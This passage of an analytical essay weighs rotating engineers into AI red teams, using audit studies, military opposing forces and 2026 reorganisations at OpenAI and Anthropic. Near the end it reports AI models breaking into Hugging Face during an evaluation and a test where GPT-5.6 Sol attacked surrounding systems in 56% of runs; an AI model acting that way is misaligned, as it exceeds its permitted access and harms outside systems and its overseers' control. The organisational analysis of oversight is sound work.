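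Rose and colleagues found that giving the board more power over internal auditors, an obvious remedy, made the auditors less objective. They varied the audit committee's power, which, according to Hoos and colleagues, meant how much control the board had over promoting internal auditors into senior management.

Rose and colleagues present this as an unintended consequence of strengthening the board. The cause is uncertain. Auditors who believe a strong board is watching may feel free to leave the difficult judgments to it. Or they may value a promotion more when it needs such a board's approval, and so become more eager to look like managers.

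The experiment by Hoos and colleagues seems to point the other way, since ambitious auditors gave risk ratings less favourable to management when they reported to the committee. But Hoos's team changed who received the findings, which helped with the risk ratings but not with the recommendations, whereas Rose's team changed who controlled the promotion, which did harm. Neither result is secure, because each experiment had fewer than 80 participants. Together they still give a reason not to assume that reporting to the board is enough to make a red team candid.

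A formal reporting line can also reveal little about an audit department's independence. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* cites a survey in which 96% of heads of internal audit agreed that internal audit reports to the audit committee. If nearly every company has the same arrangement on paper, it can't explain why some audit departments are more independent than others. The researchers therefore asked who had more influence over the department in practice.

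Managers put pressure on internal auditors whether or not the auditors rotate. FM magazine's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015) reports on a survey of 494 heads of internal audit. More than half of those in North America said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to examine high-risk areas. An order not to examine an area reduces F, and any flaws there never reach a report that someone could soften. The respondents run their departments, so a junior tester on a six-month rotation would presumably find such an order even harder to resist.

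Reporting bad news can also damage the career of an auditor at an outside firm. Walton College's *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* describes research that used data matching partners at American accounting firms to their clients. Partners who publicly reported that a client's controls were inadequate were more likely to lose that client to a colleague afterwards. They also tended to end up with less attractive clients who paid lower fees. The effect appeared stronger when the client was important to the firm's income.

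Unlike the experiments, this evidence comes from real careers. It doesn't prove that the firms were punishing candour, since a partner whose client has bad controls may have handled the client badly in other ways. But other partners will notice the pattern and may become more cautious even if no one intended a punishment. A red team could have the same problem without any rotation if the testers who delay launches tend to get the dullest assignments.

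Pay can bias auditors too, and the type of incentive seems to matter. In an earlier experiment that Eller reviews, more internal auditors chose not to report a breach of accounting rules when their pay included a bonus tied to the share price. Owning shares had no such effect. If this holds for red teamers, a bonus that depends on a successful launch would be a greater danger than the shares they already own.

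### Promotion into management and return to the builders

The auditors in these studies hope to move up into management, whereas a builder on a tour returns to their old job. *Non-auditors in the internal audit function* (Hendrix, Wai and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes rotational auditors from guest auditors. Rotational auditors come from another career, join internal audit for one to five years and intend to leave for a different role. Guest auditors have a career elsewhere and join temporarily for one or more audits. A builder who spends six months in the red team is closer to a guest auditor, and the experiments did not test guest auditors.

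In some ways a builder should feel less pressure to soften findings than a management trainee working as an auditor. Someone who dislikes the trainee's findings may be able to block the trainee's promotion. A builder guaranteed a return to the same job at the same pay has less to gain by being agreeable. The builder also has a selfish reason to be candid that the trainee lacks. An engineer who hides a weakness in a safeguard and then rejoins the team that maintains it may have to repair it in a hurry when an attacker finds it.

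In other ways, the builder is under more pressure to soften findings than Chambers's auditor. The builder knows which team they will return to and already has friends there, while the auditor doesn't know which unit will be next and may never have worked with its people. Even with a guaranteed job, the builder could still get dull work or a poor performance review.

Internal auditors treat an expected return as a danger in its own right. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* discusses finance staff who take a turn as head of internal audit and may later go back to working under the finance chief. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises the audit committee to look especially closely at how such a person assesses the department they came from and expect to rejoin. If possible, the person should also report to someone outside that department. This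 advice concerns the head of internal audit, who can steer the whole audit department away from a subject. A visiting builder has much less power, unless the red team relies on that builder for everything it knows about one system.

So the builder probably has a weaker career motive than the auditor and a stronger personal one. The personal motive is easier for the company to manage because it concentrates on a single team. An auditor who could still end up in any department has a reason to be pleasant to all of them, and no rule about assignments can remove it. A builder who will rejoin the team that makes the cybersecurity safeguards has much less reason to go easy on the team that trains the model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions. The company can therefore remove much of the problem with a cooling-off rule that keeps visitors away from their own team's work, though this gives up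 some of the knowledge they bring.

A builder assigned to attack only other teams' systems may still soften findings to earn a reputation for being reasonable, especially if their next promotion depends on people outside their old team. Keeping builders away from their own work also doesn't help if the whole company wants to launch on time.

Eller's figures give a rough idea of how much rotation would have to achieve in other ways. Suppose that a permanent tester reports a serious flaw honestly 90% of the time and a visiting builder 78% of the time, as Eller's participants expected of the two kinds of auditor. To break even, the visitors would have to raise F × A by

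0.90 / 0.78 − 1 ≈ 15%

They could do that by finding about 15% more serious flaws, or by getting the company to act on more of the ones they report. If keeping builders away from their own team's work halved the loss, so that they reported honestly 84% of the time, they would need a gain of only about 7%. The halving is a guess, and so is the assumption that engineers soften their reports as much as auditors expect other auditors to. A loss of candour on this scale would still not rule out rotation if visiting builders made the company noticeably better at finding flaws or fixing them.

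## How military opposing forces keep their skill as people change

Rotation would have a drawback even if every tester were candid. Each time a tour ends, the red team replaces someone who has learned to attack with someone who still has to learn. Armed forces have long experience of this problem because soldiers seldom stay in one post for many years, even in opposing forces, the units that play the enemy in training exercises.

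### A regiment that keeps losing people and winning battles

The US Army's 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment is the opposing force at the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, where it fights a different visiting brigade about once a month. Colonel John Rosenberger, who commanded the regiment, wrote in 1999 in *Insights from the National Training Center’s Opposing Force, Pt. 1* that it replaced about 40% of its people every year. The regiment won almost every battle, even though it had to train about 1,000 newcomers annually and its equipment dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

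The visiting brigades had the same turnover, so we can't use the comparison to measure how much turnover hurts performance. But it shows that a unit can fight very well even when two fifths of its members leave every year. Rosenberger gave several reasons for this.

Newcomers learn a few things thoroughly. The regiment uses only three training manuals. Newcomers first walk over the ground to learn how to use it. Each company practises only a handful of battle drills, such as moving some vehicles forward while others watch over them.

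The regiment also practises constantly, because people forget. Rosenberger argued that soldiers forget complex tasks sooner than simple ones. The visiting brigades had neither the money nor the time to practise as often. They were also temporary collections of units, while the regiment's different kinds of troops always trained and fought together.

Rosenberger thought testing was probably the most influential difference, and he said the rest of the Army had nothing like the regiment's system. Nobody there may fight or lead until they have passed written and oral exams, served an apprenticeship and demonstrated their skills in practice. Even the commander has to show that he can assess the terrain and the enemy.

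Rosenberger writes in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3* that every vehicle commander in the regiment, not just the officers, rehearses the plan before each battle. This protects the regiment when it suddenly loses people. By the end of a battle, a junior sergeant or corporal is often commanding a platoon or even a company. A unit that spreads knowledge this widely should also cope better when people leave for another post.

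Rosenberger was judging his own regiment, and readers who commented on a republished version of his essay online had less flattering explanations for the regiment's success. They said it fights on the same ground every month, is usually the defender, and knows how visitors usually attack and what they are trying to achieve. Its soldiers can also go home to wash and sleep. One reader pointed out that the Army had since reorganised its brigades much as Rosenberger wanted, and the regiment still regularly beat them.

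Rosenberger denied that familiar ground and frequent fights fully explained the regiment's wins. But he also wrote that soldiers who know how to use the ground can't lose, and that the frequency of training is "absolutely critical". One reader suggested sending the regiment to a different training centre to see how it did. If it kept winning, its drills and tests would deserve much of the credit.

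Without such a trial, the regiment is good evidence that a unit can stay skilled despite heavy turnover, but not that any one of its methods makes this possible. An AI company could copy the drills and tests but not the familiar ground, because it replaces its models every few months.

The regiment has recently had to change what it practises. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, its colonel and four other officers describe six months of debate among its leaders during the previous autumn and winter. Drones and other sensors had made it harder to hide on the battlefield, and produced more information than a small staff could interpret. The regiment had always relied on simple, flexible plans, but every new capability required more coordination. It also had to avoid a battle of attrition, because its opponents outnumber it nearly eight to one.

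The leaders had little room for extra money or people, so they combined two existing companies into a new unit, Centaur Squadron, which finds the visiting brigade and weakens it before the main battle. Soldiers do most of this work in a zone three to five kilometres deep, and drones and other unmanned systems do most of it in the next five to ten kilometres.

The officers describe their own work and give no figures for turnover or victories. Their account still suggests a limit to Rosenberger's methods. A small set of drills is easy to pass on while the enemy keeps fighting the same way, but when the enemy changes, the veterans have to learn too. Red teamers face the same problem whenever the builders change how a model works.

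### What turnover of 40% costs

In a unit of constant size, the average share of people who have not yet qualified is

unqualified share = yearly turnover × qualifying time in years

Rosenberger doesn't say how long newcomers took to qualify. If it was six months, then

0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20

so 20% of the regiment would be unqualified at any time. If 1,000 newcomers are 40% of the regiment, it has about 2,500 people, and about 500 of them would still be in training.

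This is only an average, and it assumes nobody leaves before qualifying. If all 1,000 newcomers arrived on the same day each summer, 40% of the regiment would be unqualified for the next six months, and everyone would be qualified for the rest of the year. A red team that replaces all its visiting builders at once would likewise be weakest just after the change. The formula also leaves out the time qualified people spend teaching and examining the others.

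Halving the qualifying time reduces the unqualified share as much as halving turnover does, which is one advantage of having only a few drills to learn. Tests keep unqualified soldiers out of the fight but don't reduce their share of the regiment. Turnover therefore leaves the regiment with fewer available soldiers instead of making it fight badly, and the shortage is easy to see. A red team that puts newcomers straight to work may not notice its loss of skill, because an unskilled tester who finds nothing looks much like a skilled one testing a sound system.

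If everyone serves a tour of the same length, yearly turnover is one divided by that length in years. The formula then becomes

unqualified share = qualifying time / tour length

Annual turnover of 40% corresponds to tours of 2.5 years, so the six months needed to qualify are again 20% of the tour. A builder who took three months to learn to attack would be unqualified for half of a six-month tour.

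### The Air Force's professional enemies

US Air Force fighter pilots used to practise against squadron mates who flew the same aircraft, until heavy losses in Vietnam led the Air Force to create a permanent, professional opposing squadron in 1972, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *64th Aggressor Squadron*. The new squadron's pilots flew like those of the Soviet Union and other potential enemies.

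TWZ's *Inside The Air Force's Elite Aggressor Program* reports that American pilots in the Korean War shot down about ten enemy aircraft for each one they lost, but by 1968 the ratio in Vietnam was only 2.5. Red Baron, an Air Force study of every significant air battle in Vietnam, identified training as a critical weakness. Pilots had little or no experience of fighting aircraft that performed differently from their own.

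The old arrangement was like having builders take turns attacking each other's work. Even if the squadron mates tried hard to win, it had limited value because both sides had the same equipment and habits. This is good evidence that attackers who share the builders' assumptions will miss things. The Air Force still used its own pilots as the enemy, but it chose experienced ones, taught them to fight differently and gave them different aircraft.

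Lieutenant Colonel Jan Stahl, who had been an aggressor for more than a decade, told TWZ that candidates for the squadrons had to be highly experienced instructors. The aggressors checked each candidate, looking for people who wanted to teach the visiting pilots and not just to beat them.

Each new aggressor then specialised in one subject. Stahl specialised in radar-guided missiles. He saw real ones taken apart, consulted experts at the CIA and went to trade shows in Russia and China. Becoming an expert took several years, and anyone who completed the certification received a Russian rouble engraved with their name.

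A standard length for an aggressor's tour is hard to find. Stahl spent about three years with his first aggressor squadron on active duty. If specialising took two years and everyone served for three, two thirds of a squadron would still be learning at any time. The learners would still be useful, since they arrive as expert pilots, but each person would serve only one year as a full specialist.

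The Air Force reduces this loss by using reservists. When Stahl left active duty, he joined the reserves and kept flying with the same squadron. He later commanded a reserve squadron that lends experienced pilots to the active units at Nellis. Pilots who leave active duty can join it and stay at the base, which keeps their knowledge there.

Closing a squadron loses more skill than steady turnover does, because nobody remains to teach newcomers. When budget cuts closed Stahl's squadron in 2014, he saw that the Air Force could not immediately replace it with an equivalent. Several years later, the remaining aggressors at Nellis could meet only about 70% of demand.

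There is little evidence about what aggressors take back to ordinary units. Stahl moved on to testing F-16s before commanding the reserve squadron. General Herbert Carlisle, another former aggressor, went on to lead Air Combat Command, and in 2016 wanted aggressors to outnumber the newest fighters by three or four to one. His career suggests that a former attacker may support attackers from a senior post, but one case doesn't show what most aggressors do. Aggressors also pass on their knowledge without changing jobs, by fighting visiting pilots and teaching them what they did wrong.

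The Air Force's dogfight record can't be used to separate the effect of aggressor training from the effects of better aircraft or the quality of opponents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Aggressors* (2017) calls the programme's success "indisputable" because no Air Force plane had lost a dogfight since it began. But the Air Force also got much better planes. The F-15, whose designers had used the lessons of the Red Baron study, had won more than 100 dogfights without a loss in American and foreign service.

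Two other pieces of evidence relate more directly to training. The US Navy started its own programme, Top Gun, in 1969, and its dogfight results improved sharply in the remaining years of the Vietnam War. The magazine gives no Air Force results for the same years for comparison. It also reports that F-15 pilots lost early practice fights against aggressors in much cheaper F-5s, then became unbeatable after training with them. The pilots improved while flying the same aircraft. But their later wins may partly reflect how well they had learned to beat these particular opponents.

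### Hiring the enemy

The armed services did not have enough pilots, mechanics and aircraft to simulate all the enemy forces they needed for training, so they hired private companies. The most they could spend under the air support contracts they awarded in fiscal years 2015 to 2020 was almost $8 billion, according to *Military Air Support* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. That figure also includes aircraft for training the ground controllers who direct air strikes.

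Most of the total comes from one Air Force contract with a limit of $6.4 billion. In fiscal 2020 the Air Force committed almost $117 million under it for 9,004 flying hours, or about $13,000 an hour. The Air Force expected those hours to produce 51 extra fighter pilots.

Contractors also relieve ordinary pilots of playing the enemy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red Air Rising* (2019), Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, says these pilots "aren't jazzed up" by the role because they would prefer to practise their own missions. They also spend far less time than aggressors studying how the enemy fights. Penney was making a case for contractors and offered no figures, but her point applies to rotation. A builder who sees a red-team tour as an interruption may search half-heartedly and be less likely to find flaws, however independent the team is.

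The evidence on the quality of contractors' work is contradictory. GAO reviewed 47 official assessments from 2015 to 2020, and every contractor was rated between "satisfactory" and "exceptional". Yet in May 2022 Lieutenant General David Nahom told a Senate hearing that the contracts "aren't very effective" for advanced training at Nellis, as Defense Daily reported, though he praised the contractors' work in basic training. According to a senator quoted in Aviation Week's *Contracted Adversary Air Training ‘Inadequate’ For High-End Flight*, contractors were flying about 65% of the hours flown as the enemy.

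Both judgments could be right. The official ratings cover things such as service quality, cost and punctuality, and are based on monitoring whether suitable aircraft arrive and fly the agreed hours. None of this measures how much better the trainees fight afterwards. The Air Force also fills in a form after each exercise on whether the mission met its training objectives. That would be closer to measuring the trainees' improvement, but GAO doesn't publish the results.

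An AI company that hires outside testers could make the same mistake. A firm might deliver every hour of testing on time and earn an excellent rating while missing serious flaws. The company would learn more by checking how many serious flaws were later found in systems the firm had tested.

The contractors at Nellis probably had enough experience. They employed mostly retired military pilots, and one company advertised that it had 52 graduates of elite weapons schools. But the contractors' old jets could not closely imitate the more advanced aircraft China was introducing. *Flying Hours in Decline*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force decided to stop using contractors at Nellis and in Alaska and create a permanent force of F-35 aggressors.

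Everstine reports in *USAF's Combat Boss Pushes For More Private Red Air* that the head of Air Combat Command wanted more contractors to play the enemy in training, even though they cannot copy the most advanced threats. They can give less experienced pilots useful practice. An AI red team could divide its work in the same way, with outside firms repeating familiar attacks on each new model while its best people look for new attacks.

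### Why a known enemy makes turnover easier

An opposing force imitates an enemy that somebody has already studied. Newcomers to the cavalry regiment can learn how the enemy fights from one of its three manuals. The Air Force also copies the enemy's appearance. *US Air Force debuts 'Reaper' camo to mimic enemy forces* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a new paint scheme meant to make pilots think harder in training.

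An AI red team looks for failures that nobody has described, so it can't write a complete manual for newcomers. It can teach them known jailbreaks and test whether they can reproduce them, but a newcomer who passes may still be poor at inventing new attacks. The regiment's tests therefore carry over best to routine work, such as checking that an old flaw has not returned.

Some of the aggressors' work is closer to an AI red team's. Stahl said that no other country trains as much with stealth fighters as the United States, so aggressors have to guess how an enemy would respond to these aircraft. Experience in many different fights probably helps more with such guesses than a manual does. If so, frequent turnover would do more damage to an AI red team than to a cavalry regiment.

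An opposing force also has a different purpose from an AI red team. It exists to train its opponents, and a visiting brigade that loses has still learned something. An AI red team has to find flaws and persuade the company to act on them, sometimes by delaying a product. We can therefore learn about attackers' skill from the military cases, but very little about whether attackers would report honestly on people they expect to work with again.

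### How long a group stays fresh

Long tours have an advantage because people spend a smaller share of them learning, but a group might get worse if the same people stay together for too long. Katz (1980), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, looked for this decline among 50 research and development groups in one American company's laboratory. The study was published as a journal article in 1982.

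Katz calculated the average time each group's current members had worked in it. Nine managers rated the performance of the groups they knew. Groups did best when the average was between two and four years, and significantly worse when it was less than 1.5 years or five years or more. None of the ten groups that averaged five years or more was among the laboratory's better performers.

Neither the engineers' ages nor their time at the laboratory explained the decline. Katz thought the cause was a lack of communication. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the engineers listed everyone they had talked to about work. Members of the longest-standing groups talked less to each other, to other divisions of the company and to outside professionals. Once Katz controlled for these differences, a group's average tenure was no longer significantly associated with its performance.

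*An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) describes a common belief among engineers that stable groups come to think they have a monopoly on knowledge in their field. A red team that thought it had such a monopoly might ignore a new kind of attack because outsiders discovered it.

The group's average tenure mattered more than any one person's. Engineers with at least five years on a project communicated about as much as newer colleagues in groups with a similar average tenure. This suggests that a red team can keep its veterans without going stale if enough new people join them.

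The study has serious limits. Katz compared different groups at one time rather than following them as they aged, so weaker groups may have stayed together for some other reason. The ratings were managers' opinions. Three earlier studies also found that performance rose and then fell, but the peak came at about 16 months in one and between three and four years in the others. None of these groups was assigned to attack a system, so a red team should not treat any of the figures as a target.

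A group's average tenure is also easy to confuse with the length of a tour. If people arrive at a steady rate and all serve equally long tours, their average time served so far is half a tour. Katz's best range of two to four years would then require tours of four to eight years. A cavalry regiment with tours of 2.5 years would average only 1.25 years, within the range where Katz's groups did poorly.

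If people instead leave at random, at a steady rate of 40% a year, the average is

1 / 0.40 = 2.5 years

because a few people stay for much longer than the rest. Two teams can therefore have the same turnover while only one keeps any real veterans.

Since 2002, US law has required the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years, mainly to stop auditors from becoming too close to their clients. The limit happens to match the point at which Katz's groups did worse. The rule replaces only a few senior people. The accounting firm can stay, along with its files and junior staff, so the new partner does not have to start from nothing.

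March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, uses a simulation to explain why newcomers can help even when they know less than the people they replace. The simulated world has 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. An organisation has 50 members, who each start with a random belief, or no opinion, about each fact, and an official view, which starts with no opinions.

In each round, members who disagree with an official opinion may adopt it. The official view can also change to match the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with it about a fact, the chance that it changes is

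1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is how readily the official view learns and k is the number of better-informed members who disagree with it minus the number who agree. If p is 0.5 and k is 3, the chance is 87.5%.

The official view can improve only while somebody better informed disagrees with it. If members adopt official opinions quickly, they soon all agree, and any remaining mistakes become permanent. Moderate turnover then helps because newcomers bring different beliefs, some of them better. If members adopt official opinions slowly, plenty of disagreement already exists, and turnover does harm because people leave before they have learned much.

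March also let the world change, giving each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every round. Without turnover, the official view improved for a while, then got worse until it was no better than guesswork. When each member had a 10% chance of being replaced in every round, the official view stayed moderately accurate. A later simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found that a low level of turnover helped.

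AI systems change quickly, so this is a reason for some turnover in a red team. It is a weaker reason to fill the vacancies with builders, because March warns that newcomers help much less if their beliefs are already close to the official view, and builders from the same company may hold such beliefs. A round in the simulation has no fixed length, so a company can't use the 10% figure to decide how long a tour should last.

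The simulation may exaggerate the need for newcomers, because nobody in it observes the world. Members learn only from the official view, which is updated only from their beliefs. But a red teamer can try an attack and see whether it works, so a permanent team can discover some of its own mistakes.

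## Whether findings are acted on more when attackers work beside builders

Supporters of rotation also expect a company to act on more of the red team's findings when they come from the builders' colleagues. If that's true, the red team's closeness to the builders could be worth some loss of independence.

### Whose advice managers follow

The best measurements again come from internal audit. Some companies use their audit department as a management training ground, where people spend a few years before moving into management. In *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) looked for a benefit of this practice by surveying 355 heads of internal audit. The respondents thought senior managers were more likely to use recommendations from auditors in a training ground than from other internal auditors. Most earlier research had found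 the practice harmful.

Heads of internal audit can only give their impression of what managers do, and those who run a training ground may want to think well of it. The researchers therefore added two experiments. One used 147 executives with an average of about 25 years' experience. The other used 47 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who averaged about 13 years' experience. Both groups responded as the survey had suggested.

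The main reason was that managers thought auditors in a training ground had more natural ability. Companies often choose promising people for these posts, and managers know it. A red-team tour would probably increase a tester's influence in this way only if the company sent engineers whom the builders already admired. If team leaders sent whoever they could most easily spare, builders might dismiss the red team's reports more readily. A permanent red team could gain some of the same influence by hiring well-known engineers, since a reputation for ability doesn't depend on planning to return to a building job.

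Outsiders may react differently from builders. The external auditors in Messier's study doubted the objectivity of rotating staff. Similarly, an AI company's builders could pay more attention to a visiting colleague's findings while a government institute gave those findings less weight.

Any extra influence internal auditors gained from rotation did not give companies better accounts overall. Christ and colleagues found that rotation was associated with lower financial reporting quality. But internal auditors also give advice that never affects the accounts, so managers may have benefited in other ways.

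Managers may also follow some advice because it is easy to follow. A red teamer who recommends two-day patches will probably have more recommendations adopted than one who recommends two-month delays. A company that wants to measure A, the chance that it acts on an honest report, should therefore count only reports that describe a flaw's severity accurately.

Greater influence can also make up for only so much lost candour. If visiting builders lost as much candour as Eller's participants expected of management trainees, and found no more flaws than permanent testers, A, the share of honest reports acted on, would have to rise by about 15% to compensate. A company that now acts on 60% of honest reports would have to reach 69%, but one that acts on 90% would have to reach 104%, which is impossible. On these figures, influence alone can't justify rotation at a company that already acts on more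 than about 87% of honest reports, and companies that ignore their red teams have the most to gain.

### OpenAI moves its safety teams closer to research

Most public information about AI companies is about where a team sits in the organisation, not whether its people rotate. A safety team can join the research department without its members becoming builders or expecting to return to an old team. They then share a boss with the builders, which may increase their influence and reduce their candour.

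OpenAI made such a change in July 2026. Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been vice-president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), and became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving.

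Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement, Chen also said that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This argument is reasonable, since Ren and colleagues found in interviews that red teaming often started late. A safety team that hears about a design in the first week of work on it can ask for a small change rather than a long delay.

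One executive now answers for both research progress and safety, and the risk is that this person can settle a conflict between the two before anyone more senior hears of it. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years. The first attempt evidently didn't solve the coordination problem for good, though releases had also become more frequent since then.

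Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness at that point. The Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. Separate people were made responsible for biological and cybersecurity risks, according to the report.

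The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI denied it.

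Both accounts say that senior specialists handle separate risks. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team, which is a smaller difference than the headlines suggest. Dylan Scandinaro, the former head of Preparedness, now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.

OpenAI called the change streamlining, and made it while preparing to sell shares to the public. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team until 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". The Next Web objects more specifically that no single team now sees all the risks. For example, a biologist and a hacking expert might each consider a model acceptable without either asking what it could do by combining biology and hacking. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell who had made a bad decision.

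The same article gives a good argument for the change. People can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, but specialists who sit with the engineers can raise a problem in time to fix it.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, both arguments are somewhat weaker. Jain can compare the specialists' findings, so at least one person sees all the risks. But specialists who report to the head of safety are less closely tied to the builders than the Financial Times account implies, so the change may give them less influence than its supporters hope.

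### A warning that did not reach the right people

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a warning that the company did not act on in time. In late May, an internal team noticed early signs of the behaviour that later led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much those signs mattered, and the company resumed its tests. The break-in followed within days. OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

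The missed warning came before the July reorganisation, so it isn't evidence against that change. It does support Chen's point that OpenAI had trouble coordinating its safety work. But OpenAI doesn't identify the team that noticed the signs, so it's unclear whether closer contact with the builders might have helped or whether the team already worked beside them and that wasn't enough.

OpenAI's remedy relies mainly on rules. The company is writing clearer instructions on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a training run or approve its restart. Under a new procedure described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), severe alerts from its monitoring software page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

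Under this rule, work stops by default, and the people who want to continue have to make their case. Testers need much less influence than they would if they had to persuade someone to stop the work, so the rule partly substitutes for rotation. It still depends on candour, because the researchers whose work would stop help judge whether the alarm is false. It also covers only failures that the monitors can detect, so it would not help a red teamer who thinks a model gives subtly bad medical advice.

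### What OpenAI did after the reorganisation

OpenAI acted on safety findings after the July changes. On August 7 it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. Later that month it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

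OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first the company had given any model. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and had restarted the large training run on August 28. So OpenAI could still give a model its most serious rating after the disputed change to the Preparedness team.

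OpenAI also built a new test from the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in. The test checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI published these results about six weeks after it connected its models to the break-in, which is a quick response. However, it credits several long-running alignment projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the incident can't explain all of the improvement.

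The system card for GPT-6 Astra reported new jailbreaks that OpenAI had found itself, so the reorganisation had not stopped the company from finding or publishing them.

Crediting the reorganisation with the August response would still be a mistake. OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, so the written rule may have mattered more than who reported to whom. The Hugging Face break-in had also just made the danger public, and a company would probably take warnings seriously for a few months after that however it organised its staff. A better test would be how the company responds to a serious but unglamorous flaw found a week before a launch, when no reporters are asking about safety.

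Staff pressure is another possible explanation for the pauses. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that some people in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and others whose job was not to raise objections. If Nemeth is right about the value of sincere dissent, their support may have made the warnings harder to dismiss. But the break-in alone could explain the pauses.

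Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four departures from ethics and safety posts, including Heidecke's. So if OpenAI starts acting on more or fewer findings, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the new structure or the new people caused the change.

### Anthropic's red team outside the technical departments

In 2025 Anthropic's best-known attackers, the Frontier Red Team, worked further from the builders, in the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark. The team had about 15 researchers who studied how people might misuse the company's models, especially in ways that threaten national security. Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to technical leaders. Goldman (2025) writes in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* that the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to technical security and research.

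Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision". The team was supposed to produce evidence for public debate as well as company decisions, and unlike similar groups elsewhere, it had explicit instructions to publicise its findings. A team that can publish has influence that a visiting builder usually lacks, because managers know that if they ignore a flaw, customers and officials may read about it. But the company still controls what the team publishes.

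The team affected a launch despite its distance from the builders. Because of its assessments, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model. These included better security against theft of the model and filters to block help with chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's scaling policy already linked such test results to stronger safeguards, so a written rule again helped turn a finding into action. A company can more easily accept adding safeguards than cancelling a launch, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a finding called for cancellation.

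Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. Weedon thought putting the team under policy treated catastrophic risks as political and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. This placement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, but it also showed how talk about safety can serve as business strategy.

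This suggests that a red team can be captured by pressures largely unrelated to builders. A red team inside a research department may want to play down a flaw that would delay a launch, while one inside a policy department may prefer flaws that impress officials. The policy team might spend a spare week investigating help with nuclear weapons instead of bad advice to teenagers, and might exaggerate how alarming an ambiguous result is. Exaggeration also reduces R, the chance of reporting a flaw at its true severity, and builders who notice it will probably take the next report less seriously.

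Nobody has shown that the Frontier Red Team exaggerated anything. Anthropic also had a separate safeguards team for harms such as encouraging self-harm, which limits the damage if the red team's interests are narrow. But the red team's leader, Logan Graham, said that the people who choose to join it are probably more convinced than most that AI models will keep improving. Clark said that the work was mainly for safety and not for products, but he also expected it to lead to a far larger market for AI.

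In March 2026 Anthropic moved the red team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, along with its teams on economics and the social effects of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that Clark leads the institute as head of public benefit, while someone else runs public policy. The red team therefore left the policy division but is still under Clark. The move may reduce the temptation to choose work for its value in lobbying, but it doesn't bring the attackers closer to the builders.

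The institute also hired Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, to connect its economics work to the training and development of models. A similar post for the red team could be a cheap alternative to rotation. One respected person could explain findings to the builders, track the repairs and tell the attackers about changes to the system. But the arrangement would depend heavily on that person, who would face much of the same social pressure as a builder on a tour.

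Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the real test was whether the company would put legitimate security concerns ahead of its business interests, which he thought would depend on who was in charge at the time. Written commitments reduce that dependence, but companies can withdraw them. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, then dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

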